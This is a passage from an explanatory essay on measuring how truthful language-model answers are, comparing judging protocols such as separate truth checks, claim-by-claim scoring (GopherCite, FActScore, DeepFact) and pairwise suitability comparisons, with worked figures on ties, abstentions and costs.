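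When judges are asked only about truth, a tie is the right answer on a presentation pair, but on an error pair it means the judge missed a difference in truth. A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of pair it comes from. If new instructions raise ties from 40% to 70% on presentation pairs, the judges have probably improved, but the same rise on error pairs means they now miss more errors.

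### Inserted errors and natural errors

People may detect inserted errors more or less often than the errors models make on their own. A wrong date inserted by a researcher can be hard to catch because few people know the right one. But models' own errors can also be hard to catch, because they are often popular misconceptions or come with invented evidence, like the statistics that persuaded Wen and colleagues' judges.

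Differences between the two answers can also reveal an error. If one answer gives the tower eight storeys and the other nine, the judge knows that at least one is wrong and what to look up. Independently written answers often mention different facts and so lack this hint. A high detection rate on nearly identical answers may therefore overstate how often judges would detect errors in ordinary comparisons.

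An inserted error can also make an answer less coherent. If someone changes the date of the Moon landing to 1959 but keeps a sentence about President Nixon's phone call to the astronauts, a judge can spot a problem without knowing when the landing took place. The judge has still found a falsehood, but through a contradiction that a natural error might not produce. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have left surface patterns that reveal the altered answer.

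Researchers can reduce this risk by having the same person edit both answers, inserting a falsehood into one and replacing a true detail with another true detail in the other. They can then ask a separate group which answer reads more naturally, without asking about truth. If that group usually picks the true answer, the pairs measure sensitivity to awkward writing as well as the ability to detect falsehoods.

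Even perfectly controlled pairs measure only the judges. In the earlier example of models X and Y, error pairs could show how strongly truth affects the judges' choices, but not how often either model makes false statements or how much more suitable Y's answers are.

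## What is gained by judging each answer on its own first?

Controlled pairs can test the judges, but measuring how often models X and Y make false statements requires checking the answers they actually give. In a two-stage protocol, checkers first label each answer, on its own, as true or false. Other judges then compare suitability in the pairs where both answers are true.

### The protocol

1. **Set the rules.** Decide which standard of truth applies, which sources count as evidence, and how to score an answer that mixes true and false claims.
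2. **Prepare the answers.** Remove the models' names and the formatting, and shuffle the answers so that checkers don't see two answers to the same question together. Keep the wording, including qualifications like "may".
3. **Check each answer.** Split long answers into single claims, look for evidence on each one, and label it true, false or unverifiable. Label answers like "I don't know" non-committal. Flag any answer that misleads without a false statement, like the remark about the closed garage.
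4. **Settle disputes.** Have two checkers work independently. Where they disagree, a third person reads their evidence and decides.
5. **Compare suitability.** Take the questions that both models answered truthfully and show the two answers, in their original form, to new judges. Tell them that both are true, and ask which serves the question better, with ties allowed.
6. **Report the results separately.**

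Step 5 should use new judges because a checker who has spent ten minutes verifying an answer may resent it for being long.

Suppose X and Y, from the earlier example, answer 1,000 questions, and Y again wins 70% of the pairs in which truth makes no difference. If the checkers make no mistakes, the report looks like this:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Questions on which only this model's answer is true | 180 | 80 |
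| Suitability wins, out of 720 pairs with both answers true | 216 (30%) | 504 (70%) |

Both answers are false on the remaining 20 questions. None of this was visible in X's overall win rate of 34%.

Anyone who wants a single number can still calculate it. If truth always comes first, X wins 396 questions (180 + 216), Y wins 584 (80 + 504), and neither wins the other 20. Y is ahead, as it was with the ideal judge, but the table shows that its lead comes entirely from suitability.

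### GopherCite's two labels

An early version of this design comes from DeepMind. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a model that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Paid human raters saw two answers side by side, but before choosing a favourite they judged each answer on two points:

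- **Plausible:** is it a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question?
- **Supported:** is the quotation enough to convince you that the whole answer is true?

An answer could be labelled plausible or supported without earning the other label. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. Its quotation supported this claim, but the claim didn't explain why, so the answer was not plausible. Asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem, it gave an exact date, which was plausible, but the lines it quoted contained no date, so the answer was not supported.

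Raters gave both labels to 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best version to 115 short factual questions, and to 67% of its answers to 121 questions that called for an explanation. When they compared GopherCite's explanations with top-rated answers from Reddit, they preferred GopherCite's 43% of the time, counting ties as half. Menick and colleagues report that these preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content, which could not be seen from the votes alone.

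A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters gave both labels to 59.3% of GopherCite's answers. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations but with the benchmark's reference answers beside them, only 22.4% counted as truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true.

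Checkers need to ask whether a source is meant literally. They also need to look for evidence against a claim, because a model that picks its own quotations can pick misleading ones.

### Checking claim by claim

GopherCite's raters judged each answer as a whole, which is hard when it contains dozens of claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check the claims one at a time. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into statements with a single piece of information, starting from a language model's draft. Other freelancers then labelled each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The score of a biography is

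supported statements / all statements

and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out requests it declined. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. When two freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed 88 to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

The score doesn't measure truth alone, because irrelevant statements lower it. If they were excluded, PerplexityAI would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%, based on the published label shares. Some of this penalty is fair, since freelancers also called a statement irrelevant when it depended on an earlier unsupported one. But PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the request, which makes an answer less suitable rather than less true.

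SAFE, a program from 2024, uses a language model for the whole evaluation. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as splitting a long answer into facts and checking each one with a search engine rather than a fixed source. SAFE's developers combined the share of supported facts with a measure of completeness based on the length people prefer, so their final score again mixes truth with suitability.

More recent programs refine these steps. Of those *ElementCheck* (2026) compares, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact saves time by searching only when an initial confidence-based check leaves doubt.

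Human checks suggest that AI models can split answers into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense out of context. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators rated such splits on five qualities without knowing which program had made them, and all three agreed in 74 to 93% of cases.

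Deciding whether the claims are true can be much harder. In *DeepFact*, Huang (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level expertise on claims from long AI-written research reports. Working alone, they labelled only 60.8% of verifiable claims correctly, as measured against a hidden set of known answers. Under a new procedure, an AI checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an expert auditor decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, accuracy rose to 90.9%.

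The freelancers' high agreement on biographies doesn't contradict this. People can agree and still be wrong, and looking up a birthplace on Wikipedia is easier than assessing a claim about research. The specialists' results are a strong reason to include step 4, even when the checkers are experts.

AI checkers can also produce an accurate average while mislabelling many individual claims, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. For each of the three systems, the best of Min and colleagues' automated methods came within two percentage points of the human score, though they warn that its individual judgements are imperfect. Such a method may be good enough to estimate a model's rate of false statements, but it is less reliable for choosing which pairs go to the suitability judges, because that choice depends on each label.

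### One false claim in five, or two in twenty?

Suppose answer A makes five claims, one of them false, and answer B makes twenty, two of them false. Both are false answers under the strict definition. Which is worse depends on whether one compares the number of false claims, their share of all claims, or their severity. In the table, a dangerous error counts for 10 points and a harmless one for 1.

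| Measure | A | B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false claims | 1 | 2 | A |
| Share of claims that are false | 20% | 10% | B |
| Severity, if A gets a drug dose wrong and B gets two dates wrong | 10 | 2 | B |
| Severity, if A gets a date wrong and B gets a dose and a date wrong | 1 | 11 | A |

The last result holds even per claim, since 1/5 is less than 11/20.

The same problem arises with real models. According to Min and colleagues' automated checks, about the same share of GPT-4's and ChatGPT's statements were supported by Wikipedia. But GPT-4 made 61 statements per biography and ChatGPT made 37, so GPT-4 made about 1.6 times as many of both supported and unsupported statements.

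The number of false claims is the better measure if the reader will act on everything in the answer, as with instructions for taking a medicine. The share of false claims is better for a reader who will pick out one or two facts, but padding lowers it. Adding fifteen obvious truths to A would cut its share from 20% to 5%.

Both measures depend on how the checkers split the text. "Luna 3 photographed the far side in 1959" could be one claim or two. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) gave three linguistics students the same AI-drafted lists of claims and let them add, edit or delete items. On average, only 75% of the claims that appeared in either of two students' finished lists appeared in both.

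Severity is the most meaningful measure and the hardest to define. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that existing scores based on the share of supported claims barely change when an answer has errors in key information, and can be similar for answers of very different quality. Weighting claims by importance would help, but according to the paper, it is unclear where the weights should come from. The paper's own measures were only moderately better than the existing ones.

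A simpler option is to report how many claims each answer makes, how many are false, and how many of the false ones could cause harm. Evaluators should still decide beforehand which figure determines the ranking. Otherwise they could choose whichever one favours the model they expected to win.

### Answers that are neither true nor false

Non-committal answers need their own label, because a cautious model would score too high or too low if checkers could only choose between true and false.

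Take the earlier example of the bold model, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong, and the cautious one, with 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 non-committal. Suppose a true answer earns one point, a non-committal answer earns nothing, and a false answer costs c points. The scores are then

Bold: 60 − 40c

Cautious: 40 − 10c

The cautious model comes first whenever c is more than 2/3. If a false answer loses as many points as a true one gains, the bold model scores 20 and the cautious one 30. Scores under that rule can range from −100 to +100, as on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience. If evaluators publish all three counts, readers can choose their own value of c. Someone checking drug doses would set it high, and someone looking for quiz ideas might set it close to zero.

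It matters whether evaluators report results for all questions or only for attempted ones. Menick and colleagues let GopherCite reply "I don't know" when a reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted 70% of the short factual questions, about 90% of its attempts received both labels, up from 80% when it attempted them all. Per 100 questions, however, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 poor ones, compared with 80 and 20 before, so it lost 17 good answers while avoiding 13 poor ones.

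Checkers also need to distinguish non-committal answers from unverifiable ones. "I don't know whether Ohio has another baseball team" is non-committal, while "Ohio has only one baseball team" is a claim that is unverifiable if the checker's sources don't cover it. Lewis and colleagues criticise earlier claim-checking methods for treating both kinds of answer, as well as opinions, as hallucinations.

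Their human evaluation shows how much this matters. The students labelled 888 claims from chatbot conversations, comparing each reply with a supporting document:

| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 418 |
| Opinion, or otherwise impossible to check | 227 |
| Lacking evidence | 213 |
| Abstention | 22 |
| Contradicted by the source | 8 |

With only two labels, 470 of the claims would have counted as hallucinations, although the sources contradicted only 8. The students applied the five labels consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The shares aren't typical of chatbots, because the sample deliberately included extra abstentions and contradictions. A wider search would probably have settled many of the 213 claims that lacked evidence.

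Checking claims one at a time may also have made the students stricter. They disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 26.4% of replies, and in most of these they found something unverifiable that earlier annotators had accepted. Lewis and colleagues caution that different instructions could also explain this.

### Single answers or pairs?

There is some evidence that comparing two answers draws a judge's attention to superficial qualities. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, either showed an AI judge both answers at once and asked it to choose, or had it score each one separately and counted the higher score as its choice. In 319 deceptive pairs, one answer followed the user's instruction and the other looked good but didn't. Another 1,131 human judgements came from ordinary pairs. The table shows how often each judge made the same choice as people.

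| AI judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scoring each answer separately worked better on the deceptive pairs, while comparing the two answers worked better on the ordinary ones. The advantage of separate scoring fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent for current models. The hidden fault in the deceptive pairs was a failure to follow instructions, which makes an answer less suitable rather than false.

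Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that judges gave for wrong choices in the deceptive pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with an answer but chose it anyway. The judge couldn't have discounted the fault this way if someone else had already recorded it as a separate label.

A weakness of separate scores is that they often tie. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) built 403 pairs of answers that were similar in style and factual accuracy, but only one answer in each pair used information about the user appropriately. Five AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. The better answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. When the same judges saw both answers together, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. Separate scoring reaches only 81% even if each tie counts as half right.

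Ties are less of a problem for truth than for suitability, because two equally true answers should get the same label. A tie loses information only when one answer is better by less than the labels can express. This is common with suitability, which varies by degree, and much rarer when a short answer is either true or false. The protocol therefore labels the truth of each answer separately and compares answers for suitability.

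Comparing answers can still help find false ones after each has been checked on its own. Evaluators can look for answers that contradict each other even though the checkers labelled both true, and send them back for another check.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a combined method, in which the judge assessed each answer separately and then compared them with those assessments in view. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. On ordinary pairs, it changed accuracy by at most a few points.

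Neither study had people judge the same pairs both ways, but Liu and colleagues had two people assess single answers. On average, they recognised 76% of the faulty answers and wrongly rejected 5.5% of the good ones. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people facing complex choices concentrated on a few pieces of information. That research makes a similar effect in human judges plausible, but it doesn't show how large it would be when they compare the truth of two answers.

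### What the truth check can get wrong

Rating each answer on its own doesn't remove the halo effect or stop judges from missing errors, as experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues showed.

Such mistakes can make two models look equally truthful. Suppose checkers find all of X's false answers but only half of Y's, because Y writes so convincingly. Both models then appear to give false answers to 10% of questions. The missed errors also distort the suitability comparison. Of the 200 questions that Y got wrong, checkers would label 100 of Y's answers true, and X's answer would be true on 90 of those. The suitability judges would get 810 pairs instead of 720, including 90 in which Y's answer is false.

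Splitting answers into claims should help, as it did for Li and Chaturvedi's AI judges. Evaluators can also mix in answers with inserted errors, some written like X's and others like Y's, to measure how many errors checkers catch in each style. If checkers catch only half of the errors in text that resembles Y's, an observed error rate of 10% for Y suggests a true rate of about 20%.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether an answer is true. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which no short quotation can prove. Sources and checkers can also be wrong. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that freelancers had marked as unsupported, they found three labelling mistakes and one case in which Wikipedia was inconsistent.

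The best way to handle unverifiable answers is to report a range. If 10% of model X's answers are false and 5% are unverifiable, then between 10% and 15% are actually false. Model Y, with 20% false answers, is clearly worse. A model with 12% could be better or worse than X, and the evaluators should say so.

### Cost

Careful checking is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, so checking 1,000 answers of that length from each of two models would cost $8,000 with one checker per answer, before paying anyone to compare suitability. A sample of 200 questions would cost $1,600. If X and Y differed by ten percentage points on that sample, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the sample would be enough to show which model is more truthful but not by how much.

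If evaluators can't check every claim, they should sample claims from the whole answer. Min and colleagues found that statements later in a biography were less accurate, so checking only the opening would overstate the model's accuracy.

Truth labels save more work as the number of models grows, because evaluators can reuse each label in every comparison that includes that answer. Ten models answering 1,000 questions produce 10,000 answers to check but 45,000 possible comparisons. An eleventh model adds 1,000 answers and 10,000 comparisons.

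### Comparing suitability only when both models are right

The suitability judges see only questions that both models answered truthfully, which tend to be the easier ones. Take the earlier case in which X and Y err only on the hard half of the questions, where X's answer is false 20% of the time and Y's 40%. Out of 100 questions, both answers are true on 50 easy ones and 24 hard ones. If Y wins 80% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, its reported win rate is

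(0.8 × 50 + 0.5 × 24) / 74 = 70%

If easy and hard questions counted equally, as they do in the test, the win rate would be 65%. Evaluators can correct for this by reporting the win rate for each group and weighting it by that group's share of the questions. The correction is imperfect because the hard questions that both models get right may also be unusual.

The problem is worse for weak models. If X were wrong on 80% of questions and Y on 90%, both answers would be true on only 2%, so 1,000 questions would give the judges 20 pairs of answers to compare. When evaluators rank many models, they also compare each pair of models on a different set of questions, so a Bradley–Terry model of suitability would combine results from effectively different tests.

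Evaluators could instead correct every false claim with as little editing as possible, then compare the answers' suitability on all the questions. This works for a wrong date, but not when the whole answer rests on the error, such as the explanation that we see only one side of the Moon because the Moon does not rotate.
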